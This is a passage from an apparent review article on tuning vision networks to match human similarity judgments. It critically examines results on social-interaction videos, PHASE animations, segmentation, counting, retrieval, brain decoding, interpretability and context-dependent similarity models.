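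Predictions improved, but the attributes reported to improve varied, and only valence was reported every time. For TimeSformer, the largest gains were in valence and dominance. Communication improved modestly and arousal hardly changed. Before training, the probe already predicted intimacy well. The 2026 revision, which tests V-JEPA 2.1, reports gains in valence, arousal and dominance. Garcia and Isik's conference abstract gives intimacy, valence and communication as examples of attributes that improved.

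Some of this variation is expected with only 50 test clips, since a correlation of 0.5 then has a standard error of about 0.11. The networks also differ in what they start with. The finding for valence is believable, since people who sort clips by what others are doing would plausibly separate happy clips from sad ones, especially in a set with 21 clips of crying and 18 of laughing. Supporting the claim for the other attributes would require more clips.

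The researchers also traced which parts of the frame most affect the embedding. Their examples are the five clips where the original V-JEPA 2.1 and the trained version differ most. In these clips, the original concentrates on one region, often a torso or a limb, while the trained version spreads its attention over faces, hands and both people. The difference, measured as one minus the correlation between the two attention maps, averages 0.18 over all clips and ranges from 0.29 to 0.61 for these five. This measure doesn't capture where the attention moved. Measuring how much attention falls on faces across the whole set would give better evidence of a shift toward faces than the examples do.

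### PHASE animations

A much harder test of transfer uses PHASE, a set of 500 animations of two simple shapes that move around a walled space, push objects, and help or obstruct each other. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) generated the animations with a physics simulator and a planner that gave each shape a goal. The model has to classify the shapes' relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Of the 100 test animations, 80 have wall layouts and nine have kinds of interaction that don't occur in the rest of the set.

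Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, asked at least ten people to rate each animation and used the most common rating as the correct label, because viewers often see a relationship that wasn't specified in the simulation. For example, two shapes look like friends when each has its own goal of moving the same ball to the same corner. In 296 animations, neither shape had the goal of helping or hindering the other, but the most common rating for 200 of these was friendly or adversarial.

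Malik and Isik's protocol trains a model on 400 labelled PHASE animations and tests it on the other 100. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 55% on the test set before the similarity training and 81% after it (95% interval 72% to 87%), with the largest improvement on adversarial interactions. Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, a term that normally means a model has had no training on the new task. "Linear probing on a new domain" would be more accurate, because the backbone had never trained on PHASE but the classifier on top of it learned from the 400 labelled animations.

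The result is still impressive. The pretrained network is a fair comparison, and a difference of 26 animations out of 100 is far too large to be chance. The geometric shapes also look nothing like training videos of people doing things such as brushing a child's teeth. This test gives the best reason in the study to think that the training changed something general. Running the caption-trained network through the same test would help show whether the gain depends on similarity judgments or would follow from any training about what people are doing.

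The comparison with other models and with people is less clear. Garcia and Isik give these figures for the same 100 animations:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VisualRNN | 48% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, pretrained | 55% |
| SocialGNN | 76% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained on similarity | 81% |
| SIMPLE | 83% |
| *Human agreement* | *about 83%* |

SocialGNN is a small network that receives each shape's position, speed and size, and which shapes are touching. V-JEPA works from pixels, so it is impressive that it beats SocialGNN. Garcia and Isik describe VisualRNN as another network that works from pixels, but Malik and Isik gave it the same positions and speeds as SocialGNN, without the graph of contacts. Its results therefore don't show how well an ordinary pixel-based network would do.

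SIMPLE, a different kind of model, estimates the shapes' goals, strengths and relationship, simulates the paths that would follow, and keeps the estimates whose paths best match the real ones. The study credits SIMPLE's 83%, and the figure for human agreement, to Netanyahu and colleagues. But they reported 88% for SIMPLE and 99% for the majority vote of human viewers, both scored against the simulator's labels. The lower figures presumably use the human ratings.

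Malik and Isik define "human agreement" as the share of raters who chose the most common rating, averaged over animations. A network that scores 81% therefore matches the majority about as often as a single viewer does. Human agreement is not a ceiling, because a perfect model of the majority would score 100%. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with 200 people, in which individual viewers averaged 89% on the same task when scored against the simulator's labels.

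These numbers bear on an old disagreement about how people recognise social interactions. Malik and Isik argue that much of this recognition is visual and needs no model of other minds, and they point out that SocialGNN comes close to SIMPLE with a tiny fraction of the computing time. Ying and colleagues argue that people simulate the physics and the goals behind the movements. In their tests, SocialGNN got the relationship wrong in every scene where two shapes competed for an object, apparently because two shapes tugging at a ball move much like two shapes carrying it.

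A linear classifier on a frozen video network reached 81% accuracy, which supports the visual account, but only for the three broad labels. Neural networks have more trouble with goals. The two that Netanyahu and colleagues tested identified the right goal 41% and 49% of the time, compared with 97% for people and 87% for SIMPLE. It would be worth testing whether similarity training helps with goals, and whether V-JEPA makes the same mistake as SocialGNN when shapes compete.

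### Action recognition

In the last test, Garcia and Isik checked whether the networks had lost anything they had learned earlier. They froze the networks and trained a linear probe to recognise the actions in UCF101, a standard collection of videos showing 101 kinds of action. They repeated this with three random seeds.

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 95.75 ± 0.18% | 95.70 ± 0.14% |
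| V-JEPA 2.1 | 78.17 ± 0.03% | 80.31 ± 0.06% |

TimeSformer showed no measurable drop on UCF101, and V-JEPA 2.1 gained two points. This is reassuring, since training on 200 clips could easily have led to overfitting. But UCF101 is a mild test because it contains human actions, which participants attended to when they judged the clips, so a drop was especially unlikely there. Garcia and Isik say that performance could still drop on other benchmarks.

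The probe also learns from thousands of labelled videos, enough to compensate for many changes in the distances between embeddings. Its accuracy shows that the embeddings still contain information about actions, but not that similar videos are still each other's nearest neighbours. The neighbours matter more for video search, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same videos would test them directly.

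## Which visual tasks gain and which lose

A geometry that helps action recognition may hurt other tasks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested one training recipe on many visual tasks. Counting and image retrieval improved for almost every network, segmentation and depth estimation improved for some, and ordinary image classification mostly got worse.

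The researchers used the DreamSim method, which combines LoRA with a margin loss on the unanimous NIGHTS judgments. They tuned DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP, SynCLR and an ensemble of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP on 13,900 triplets, then compared each tuned backbone with its original version. SynCLR was originally trained on generated images, so the synthetic look of NIGHTS is unlikely to have caused any change in it.

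### Segmentation and depth

Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, so it needs local information. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and produces one vector per patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. NIGHTS judgments concern whole images, so to let them affect the patch vectors, Sundaram and colleagues averaged those vectors, attached the average to the summary vector and applied the margin loss to the result. They did this for DINO and DINOv2, then froze each backbone and trained a single linear layer to label the patches.

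The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over categories, before and after tuning.

| Dataset | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.729 → 0.745 | 0.686 → 0.635 |
| ADE20k | 0.342 → 0.391 | 0.441 → 0.418 |
| Cityscapes | 0.562 → 0.573 | 0.535 → 0.528 |
| COCO | 0.810 → 0.816 | 0.759 → 0.761 |
| DAVIS2017 | 0.809 → 0.818 | 0.794 → 0.810 |

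DINO improved on all five datasets. DINOv2 got worse on the three that had contributed to its pretraining data. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning on other images moved the model away from its pretraining data. This may explain part of the decline, but DINOv2 improved on every depth measure for SUN-RGBD, which had also contributed to its pretraining.

For depth estimation, a linear layer predicts how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The researchers ran three tests with six measures each. Tuning improved 17 of 18 scores for DINO but only 10 of 18 for DINOv2. In one test, they trained the linear layer on NYUv2 and applied it to a different dataset, 4D Light Field. Tuning improved DINO on all six measures in that test.

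I̶t is hard to say how much these gains matter in practice.

The average relative error on NYUv2 was more than three times the true depth for both networks, so these probes estimate depth poorly with or without tuning. In segmentation, the original DINOv2 unexpectedly scored below its predecessor, DINO, on four of the five datasets. The researchers trained each probe for only ten passes through the data, and longer training might change the differences.

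### Counting and retrieval

To count the objects in a test image, Sundaram and colleagues found the nearest training images and used their object counts. For retrieval, they used DeepFashion2, which requires matching a customer's photo of a garment to the right picture among 21,438 shop images. Both tests depend directly on distances between embeddings.

The table also includes classification, averaged over seven datasets of natural images. Counting error is how many objects the prediction is off by, on average, on Clevr-Count, a set of simple rendered scenes. Retrieval is the share of 10,990 queries for which the closest shop image is correct.

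| Backbone | Counting error | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.25 → 1.08 | 8.02% → 11.69% | 84.6% → 82.0% |
| DINOv2 | 1.18 → 0.84 | 5.95% → 9.03% | 86.6% → 84.6% |
| CLIP | 1.09 → 0.81 | 4.59% → 8.62% | 82.5% → 82.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.97 → 0.80 | 14.88% → 16.85% | 86.3% → 82.0% |
| SynCLR | 1.05 → 0.98 | 4.88% → 8.35% | 82.8% → 82.2% |
| Ensemble | 1.10 → 0.83 | 13.54% → 23.39% | 89.4% → 88.1% |

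Tuning reduced error in 35 of 36 comparisons across three counting datasets and two error measures. On the two datasets with large numbers of objects, the typical error after tuning was still about 40 to 55 objects. The researchers suggest that counting improved because the images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, and people take number into account when they judge similarity. This is plausible, and it would mean that counting is closer to the training data than it first appears.

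Tuned backbones can also choose better examples for another model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model receives relevant examples along with its question. Sundaram and colleagues gave OpenFlamingo, a model that handles images and text, a picture to classify and the three most similar labelled pictures, as chosen by each backbone. Accuracy improved with the tuned backbones on four datasets: scenes from a game, house numbers, retinal scans and the horizontal position of simple shapes. A second model, IDEFICS2, gave similar results. None of the four tasks involves identifying the kind of object in a photograph, which is where classification got worse.

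### Classification losses

For classification, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the 19 datasets of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). Accuracy on the seven natural-image datasets fell in 35 of 42 combinations of backbone and dataset, by up to 6.7 percentage points. Results on medical and satellite images were mixed, and most changes were small. Every backbone improved on three datasets about object position or orientation, by 13 to 22 points on one of them.

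On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues list flowers and pet breeds among the datasets on which performance got worse. They attribute this to NIGHTS tuning making it harder to separate categories that look alike. People judged the NIGHTS triplets by attributes such as pose, layout and colour, not by category. Suppose two dogs of different breeds are lying in the same position, while a third dog, of the same breed as the first, is standing. An embedding that gives more weight to pose moves the two dogs that are lying down closer together, which helps with finding pictures that have a similar layout but not with telling breeds apart.

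These drops in performance are compatible with the few-shot gains of gLocal and AligNet. Both methods used THINGS judgments, which mostly compare different categories, and both limited changes to the original network's representations. gLocal's largest gains also came from recognizing broad categories with few examples, whereas the VTAB classifiers had full training sets. With that much data, a linear classifier can compensate for a direction in the representation that has only become shorter. The drops therefore suggest that LoRA tuning made some category information harder for a linear classifier to use, in addition to changing the distances between images.

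Whether a task gains can also depend on how performance is measured. On Clevr-Count, a linear classifier appears to have become less accurate for five of the six backbones, although the nearest-neighbour error fell for all six. Sundaram and colleagues prefer the error because classification accuracy treats a count off by one as no better than a count off by five. That is a good reason to use the error for counting, but the disagreement between the two measures also means that some gains may depend on using distances directly.

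### Replacing NIGHTS with other data

Any extra training might have produced these gains. To check, the researchers repeated the tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources:

- BAPPS, in which people compare small image patches with blur, colour changes or other distortions.
- THINGS, with its odd-one-out judgments about different objects.
- ImageNet, with two random images from one class and a third from another, and no similarity judgments at all.

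Tuning on NIGHTS gave the largest improvements in counting and retrieval. Tuning on BAPPS or ImageNet changed little, and tuning on THINGS made performance worse overall. NIGHTS also gave the best results on segmentation and depth. In classification, the original DINO usually beat every tuned version, and tuning on BAPPS or ImageNet often reduced performance less than tuning on NIGHTS.

Sundaram and colleagues explain the pattern by the level of similarity people judged in each dataset. BAPPS concerns details too small to matter for most tasks, while THINGS concerns broad meaning. NIGHTS falls between them, covering properties such as pose and number, which many visual tasks require. When a THINGS triplet contains an airplane, an elephant and a football, a network doesn't need the elephant's pose to match the human judgment. Training can discard that information without penalty, much as the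 naive linear transform did.

I think this explanation is probably right about NIGHTS, but the comparison is less fair to THINGS.

The THINGS answers contain a lot of disagreement, unlike those in NIGHTS, and the margin loss handles disagreement badly. Fu and colleagues had also chosen the training settings for NIGHTS. The same THINGS judgments improved few-shot classification when used with a softmax loss and a penalty that protects the original geometry. The experiment therefore shows that THINGS triplets work badly with the margin loss and the NIGHTS settings, but it can't show whether the level of similarity or noise in the answers is responsible.

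The amount of tuning also matters. Clothing retrieval improved quickly at first, then began to decline after about 1,000 steps (slightly more than one pass through the triplets), but it stayed above its original level. Agreement with human judgments is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

### Few-shot learning across existing networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied the value of human alignment by comparing 491 existing vision networks. They measured each network's agreement with more than 425,000 human judgments of Peterson's six image sets, then trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with 1 to 80 examples per class.

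They expected a U-shaped relation, for a reason that comes from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to x than to y?" If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, each answer carries

$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to $1/C$. With 10% disagreement, $C$ is 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many answers as with perfect agreement. With 30%, the student needs more than eight times as many. At 50% the answers are useless, but at 90% they are as informative as at 10%, because the student can reverse them all.

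The relation between alignment and few-shot learning was U-shaped. Networks with very high or very low alignment learned better from few examples than those in the middle, and the most aligned did best. The pattern was similar on the difficult images of ImageNet-A, where the five most aligned networks averaged 59.9% accuracy, the five closest to the mean 10.3%, and the five least aligned 30.9%, with alignment measured by Pearson correlation. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variance in one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

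The theory fits these results less closely than the shared U shape suggests. In the theory, performance is lowest at 50% agreement with people, and the left side of the U describes networks that systematically contradict people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths instead tested whether performance rises with distance from the average network. The two low points coincide only if the average network agrees with people no more often than chance.

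The study also doesn't show that training a network to agree with people would help it. The researchers corrected for ImageNet accuracy, but networks also differ in architecture, size and training data. They found that distillation and pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet each raised both alignment and few-shot accuracy, so either could produce a correlation without alignment being the cause. Networks from the same family also cluster together. All the BEiT networks, for example, had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy, so part of the curve's left arm may reflect how researchers trained one family.

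The linear transforms provide more direct evidence that the way training raises alignment can affect few-shot accuracy much more than the final level of alignment does. On OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the naive transform and gLocal agreed with people almost equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differed by more than 20 points.

### Decoding images from brain recordings

In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested NIGHTS-tuned backbones on a different task, using brain activity to identify the picture a person had seen. Ten people had viewed pictures of THINGS objects for 100 milliseconds each while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). The researchers trained a network to turn each recording into a vector close to the frozen backbone's embedding of the picture. At test time, they compared the vector for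 a new recording with the embeddings of 200 pictures of objects not used in training and picked the closest. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

They repeated the test with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, in four people who saw each picture for 500 milliseconds. The table shows how often the first choice was correct with the original and tuned backbones. In the last column, the EEG network was trained on nine people and tested on the tenth.

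| Backbone | EEG | MEG | EEG, new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 28.6% → 42.5% | 10.6% → 19.3% | 7.9% → 11.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.2% → 49.6% | 13.9% → 18.4% | 8.6% → 10.8% |
| DINO | 46.0% → 54.2% | 16.5% → 18.9% | 11.4% → 11.5% |
| DINOv2 | 20.6% → 41.9% | 8.3% → 17.7% | 9.3% → 10.2% |
| SynCLR | 44.2% → 58.4% | 16.8% → 23.2% | 11.0% → 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 47.3% → 55.0% | 18.6% → 21.9% | 12.9% → 12.8% |

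These large gains held for all four EEG networks that the researchers tried. The best combination reached 62.5%, up from 46.2% before tuning. For new people, the improvement was statistically significant only with CLIP and OpenCLIP.

gLocal performed about as well as the unaligned backbones, sometimes slightly better, even though its judgments concern objects from the same THINGS collection. So did Harmonization, a method that trains networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that a 100-millisecond glimpse mostly leaves traces of shape, colour and orientation, which NIGHTS judgments capture better than THINGS judgments do. The MEG gains fit this account less neatly because people saw those pictures five times as long.

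The result supports the idea that the kind of similarity matters, but DreamSim and gLocal differ in method as well as in the judgments they train on. DreamSim changes weights throughout the backbone, while gLocal only transforms its output. Tuning a backbone on THINGS with LoRA, or fitting a linear transform to NIGHTS, would separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

### Human judgments before pretraining

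All these methods start from a trained network. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *Beginning with You*. They first trained the image half of a CLIP network on NIGHTS from random weights, then trained the whole network on 15 million captioned images. They trained their baseline only on the captioned images.

The network trained first on NIGHTS did better than the baseline on 23 of 29 classification datasets, tied on one and did worse on five. These were zero-shot tests, in which the network matches images with class names and sees no labelled examples. Its ImageNet accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 15.1% for the baseline. The NIGHTS stage took about 3 GPU-hours, and the main training took 3,800.

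Hu and colleagues also tried the usual order, tuning the finished baseline on NIGHTS. Its accuracy at picking the right caption for a photograph fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, and they conclude that human judgments help most at the start of training. But they froze the text half of the network while tuning. Zero-shot tests require image and text embeddings to match, so changing only the image embeddings can ruin the match even if they keep all their information. In the experiments by Sundaram and colleagues, linear classifiers on tuned CLIP networks lost only half a point on average. The drop in caption accuracy is a serious problem for anyone who needs the text half, but it doesn't show that late tuning destroys the visual representation.

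The gain from starting with NIGHTS is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues report a 3.8-point gain in ImageNet accuracy but no repeated runs, and they note that random starting weights alone can shift that accuracy by several percentage points. Testing on 29 datasets doesn't resolve this, because every test compares the same two networks. Exposure to the NIGHTS images could also have helped regardless of the human judgments, since many of the images show ImageNet categories.

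### Are aligned features easier to interpret?

A network's features are patterns it responds to, such as a wheel or a striped texture. Many researchers hope human alignment will make these features easier for people to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, tested this by comparing DINOv2 with a version tuned on NIGHTS and with the newer DINOv3.

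The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates it and nine photographs with heatmaps of where it is active. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. Clicking a place with average activity scores 50%.

In an interpretability test with 119 people, the median score was 71.2% for DINOv2, 78.1% for DINOv3 and 86.8% for the tuned DINOv2. The tuned network was significantly easier to interpret than both others, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from the original's 84% to 77%. Its features also responded to smaller regions of an image and seemed to depend less on the surrounding scene. That could explain both changes, since a small region is easier to point to but leaves out context that helps classification.

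A larger study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), compared six networks without tuning any of them. In it, 377 people either located features or described them in words. Interpretability was not significantly correlated with performance on classification or segmentation. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) lists the scores from the location task next to agreement with two sets of human judgments, NIGHTS for fine similarity and THINGS for coarse.

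| Network | Interpretability | NIGHTS | THINGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | 86% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 80% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 85.1% | 40.8% |

Interpretability correlates at 0.84 with THINGS agreement and at −0.41 with NIGHTS agreement, though the NIGHTS correlation is not significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that coarse similarity matters for interpretability and fine similarity does not, but six networks are very few for such a conclusion. The larger study reports 0.84 as a rank correlation, but the scores in the table give a Pearson correlation of 0.83 and a rank correlation of only 0.60. Using the larger study's more exact score of 79.6% for DINOv3 raises the rank correlation to 0.77, which is still not significant with six networks. Interpretability also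 correlated positively with agreement on the coarse triplets of *Levels*, but not significantly.

The experiment with tuned DINOv2 seems to show the opposite, because training on fine similarity raised interpretability by more than 15 points. The results may differ because the six untuned networks all agree with NIGHTS on 83% to 88% of triplets. We can learn little from such a narrow range about what happens when training raises agreement to 95.5%, as it did for DINOv2.

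Another possible explanation is that tuning made the features more local, and similarity itself mattered little. Across the six networks, how strongly features respond to small regions correlated with the location scores at 0.91, more than either kind of human agreement did. NIGHTS tuning also tends to lower agreement with THINGS, so greater coarse alignment is unlikely to explain the improvement in DINOv2. The AligNet networks would be a good test because their training raises coarse agreement and their original versions are available for comparison.

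### What the controls rule out

Comparing a tuned network with its original version shows the combined effect of the human judgments, extra training, new images and a new loss. The studies differ a good deal in how far they separate the effect of the judgments from the effects of the other changes.

| Study | Other training data | Wrong or shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sundaram and colleagues | BAPPS, THINGS and ImageNet triplets | No |
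| Rajabi and colleagues | Two other alignment methods | No |
| Hu and colleagues | No | No |
| Colin and colleagues, tuned DINOv2 | No | No |

Sundaram and colleagues have the best control for extra training, with the same number of triplets and the same settings for every source, but this doesn't guarantee that each network learned the same amount. A pretrained network already places most ImageNet images closer to their own class than to another, and a triplet adds nothing to the margin loss once the gap is large enough. The ImageNet version may therefore have changed little.

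Training on shuffled answers would keep the NIGHTS images and the loss but remove the human information. This control matters because, in the study of mouse brains, a shuffled matrix produced much of the gain in adversarial robustness. The gLocal experiments included a test with wrong answers, but none of the NIGHTS studies in the table did.

However, random answers are an easy baseline to beat because they give the network contradictory training signals. A harder test would replace the human choices with those of an untuned network such as DINO, whose choices already match people's on 90.1% of the NIGHTS test triplets. If tuning on DINO's labels improved counting and retrieval just as much, the gains would come mainly from training on comparisons between pictures of the same kind of thing, and researchers could get much of the benefit without collecting human judgments.

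## Context and individual differences

Every training target described so far assigns each pair of items a single similarity. In the THINGS matrix, this similarity is averaged over the third objects shown with the pair and over everyone who saw it. The average is a good target if each pair has a stable similarity and people's answers scatter around it. It is a worse target if similarity changes with the situation or people differ in consistent ways, because the average may then not match anyone's judgment in any situation.

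### Objections to a single distance

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that things are similar only in some respect, and that the relevant respect depends on who is comparing them and why. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) gives the example of a beer bottle, which resembles a soda because both are drinks and cigarettes because both are age-restricted.

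Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected to modeling similarity as distance. A distance is the same in both directions, but 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Other students rated the similarity of 21 such pairs of countries, and on average they gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. Asymmetry also appeared in an experiment that did not depend on how a comparison was worded. People saw two letters flash up one after the other, one of them a standard they knew in advance. They mistook different letters for the same one 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

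Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Similarity judgments can violate this. Jamaica is close to Cuba geographically and Cuba was close to Russia politically, yet Jamaica and Russia had little in common. This objection matters less for networks because cosine distance, though always symmetric, doesn't obey the inequality either. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 between neighboring vectors and 1 between the outer two.

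Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes items by sets of features:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Suppose $f$ simply counts features, and North Korea has three, China has six and they share two. If $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the similarity of North Korea to China is 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 2 − 2 − 0.2 = −0.2. The two values differ because unshared features count for more when they belong to the first item. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many situations and is a useful approximation in many others. Symmetry is probably a safe assumption in the odd-one-out task, which has no first item.

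Tversky's best-known evidence on context is weaker. Students chose the country most similar to Austria from three options. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky proposed that the new country changed how people grouped the others, and therefore which features mattered.

Vote-splitting could produce much the same result, since Norway takes votes from Sweden and Poland takes them from Hungary. The Scandinavian countries' combined share falls only from 49% to 40%, or about three people in a group of 35. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated this kind of experiment with larger samples and a preregistered analysis plan. They found an average effect of 4.75%, but no effect when people ranked the options instead of picking one, which removes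 vote-splitting.

The effect of the third item in a triplet is poor evidence against fixed distances for a similar reason. Chrome can seem similar to moonstone when the third item is paper but not when it is tin, because tin is closest to chrome, followed by moonstone and then paper. The effect of instructions is harder to explain with fixed distances. When Wang and colleagues told people which aspect of the pictures to compare, DreamSim's single distance for each pair predicted a person's choice much less well than another person's choice did.

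### Reweighting the dimensions

Distances can survive much of this if context changes how much each dimension counts:

$$d_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2}$$

The positions $x$ stay fixed and only the weights $w$ vary. Suppose Austria differs from Sweden by 1 in politics and 4 in location, and from Hungary by 4 in politics and 1 in location. If politics has a weight of 0.7 and location 0.3, the squared distances from Austria are 5.5 to Sweden and 11.5 to Hungary. Swapping the weights changes them to 11.5 to Sweden and 5.5 to Hungary, so Hungary becomes the closer country.

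The psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed this answer in the 1980s. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, he used people's confusion errors to place 16 stimuli in a single space, then predicted how people would sort the same stimuli in four tasks. The predictions were accurate only when he assumed that attention changes the similarities from one task to the next.

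The distance is symmetric for any one set of weights, so weighting accounts for asymmetry only if the weights change with the order of the question. The transform that Attarian and colleagues fitted to bird photographs handles asymmetry more directly by treating the query and the reference separately.

### A context image that changes the similarities

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a neural network version of Nosofsky's idea. Their data come from ImageNet-HSJ, which Roads and Love collected using the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs in a grid and picked the two most similar to the query photograph in the centre. The full dataset contains 384,277 trials from 5,572 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

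Random grids would mostly contain unrelated things, such as a fire engine, a banana and a squid, and people's answers would be close to arbitrary. Roads and Love therefore fitted an embedding to the answers collected so far and chose the trials expected to most reduce the embedding's uncertainty. They took most of the surrounding pictures from the 500 images nearest to the query, so ImageNet-HSJ contains many more comparisons between similar images than THINGS.

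Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets. A triplet has the two photographs the person picked and one of the six left over, and the leftover photograph counts as the odd one out. The query serves as the context. The model first transforms each embedding and scales it to length 1:

$$\tilde x_i=\frac{Wx_i+b}{\|Wx_i+b\|}$$

It then computes the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

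$$s_{ij|c}=\tilde x_i^\top A_c\,\tilde x_j,\qquad A_c=B_c^\top B_c$$

A single linear layer produces $B_c$ from the embedding of the context image. $B_c$ has 16 or 32 rows and 768 columns, so the model compares the images along at most 32 directions, which depend on the context. These can be any directions in the embedding space, whereas Nosofsky's weights apply to fixed dimensions. With 32 rows, the layer has about 18.9 million weights, compared with 0.6 million for $W$.

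Training minimizes the softmax loss on the human choices, plus two penalties that pull $W$ and $A_c$ towards the identity matrix. The second penalty can't reach zero, because $A_c$ has rank at most 32 and so is at least 736 from the 768-dimensional identity in squared Frobenius distance. The model therefore can't return to plain cosine similarity, even when the context is irrelevant.

In one example, the context is a deer and the triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without the deer, the model pairs the cart with the canoe as vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. With the deer, it gives more weight to animals, pairs the cart with the dog and picks the canoe, matching the human answer.

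The table gives odd-one-out accuracy on held-out trials for three backbones and their AligNet versions. The context-free transform keeps $W$ and $b$ but does not use the query.

| Network | No training | Context-free transform | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
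| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Born and colleagues put the advantage of context at up to 15%. This is a relative figure that matches the AligNet networks, which gain about nine percentage points from context. Two of the original networks gain slightly more in relative terms, about 17%. A context-free transform adds at most 2.4 points to the AligNet networks, so training a fixed geometry further would probably not close the gap.

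These results show that the query helps predict the answer, but not that the query changes how similar the other images are. People in the original task picked the two photographs most like the query, not an odd one out, so the "odd" photograph is one they found less similar to the query. A model with fixed distances could identify it by choosing the photograph farthest from the query. In the example, the canoe is the only one of the three pictures without an animal, so it is also the least like a deer.

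The context-sensitive model can learn this shortcut. A linear layer can copy the context embedding into one row of $B_c$, which adds a term to each pair's score equal to the product of the two images' similarities to the context image. When the similarities are positive, this product is largest for the two images most similar to the context image.

The three-way comparison includes no such baseline, but Roads and Love's results allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. Fixed cosine similarities from a ResNet-50 put two images in the right order of similarity to the query 75.2% of the time. At that accuracy, picking the farthest of three images would be correct for between half and three quarters of the triplets, depending on how the errors overlap. All the context-sensitive scores fall in that range. The context-free models are at a disadvantage unrelated to fixed geometry, because they never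 receive the image that people were comparing against.

The test is also easy because Born and colleagues split the data by trial, not by image, so the same photographs can appear in both training and test. A fairer way to test context would be to show people the same three pictures next to different context images, ask which of the three is the odd one out, and check whether the answers change by more than fixed distances predict.

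### Noise and stable disagreement

A similarity matrix also averages over people. Suppose people choose one picture in 60% of their answers to a triplet and another in 40%. Everyone might be unsure and choose the first picture 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose the first and 40% always the second. Both cases produce the same vote shares and therefore the same soft labels. Two different people agree 52% of the time in either case, but one person asked twice gives the same answer 52% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. Researchers can distinguish the cases only by asking the same person repeatedly, or by collecting enough of that person's other answers to predict the next.

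The repeated triplets in THINGS suggest that some of the disagreement between people is stable. If so, the noise ceiling of about 67% limits only models that predict the same answer for everyone, and a model given the participant's identity could exceed it.

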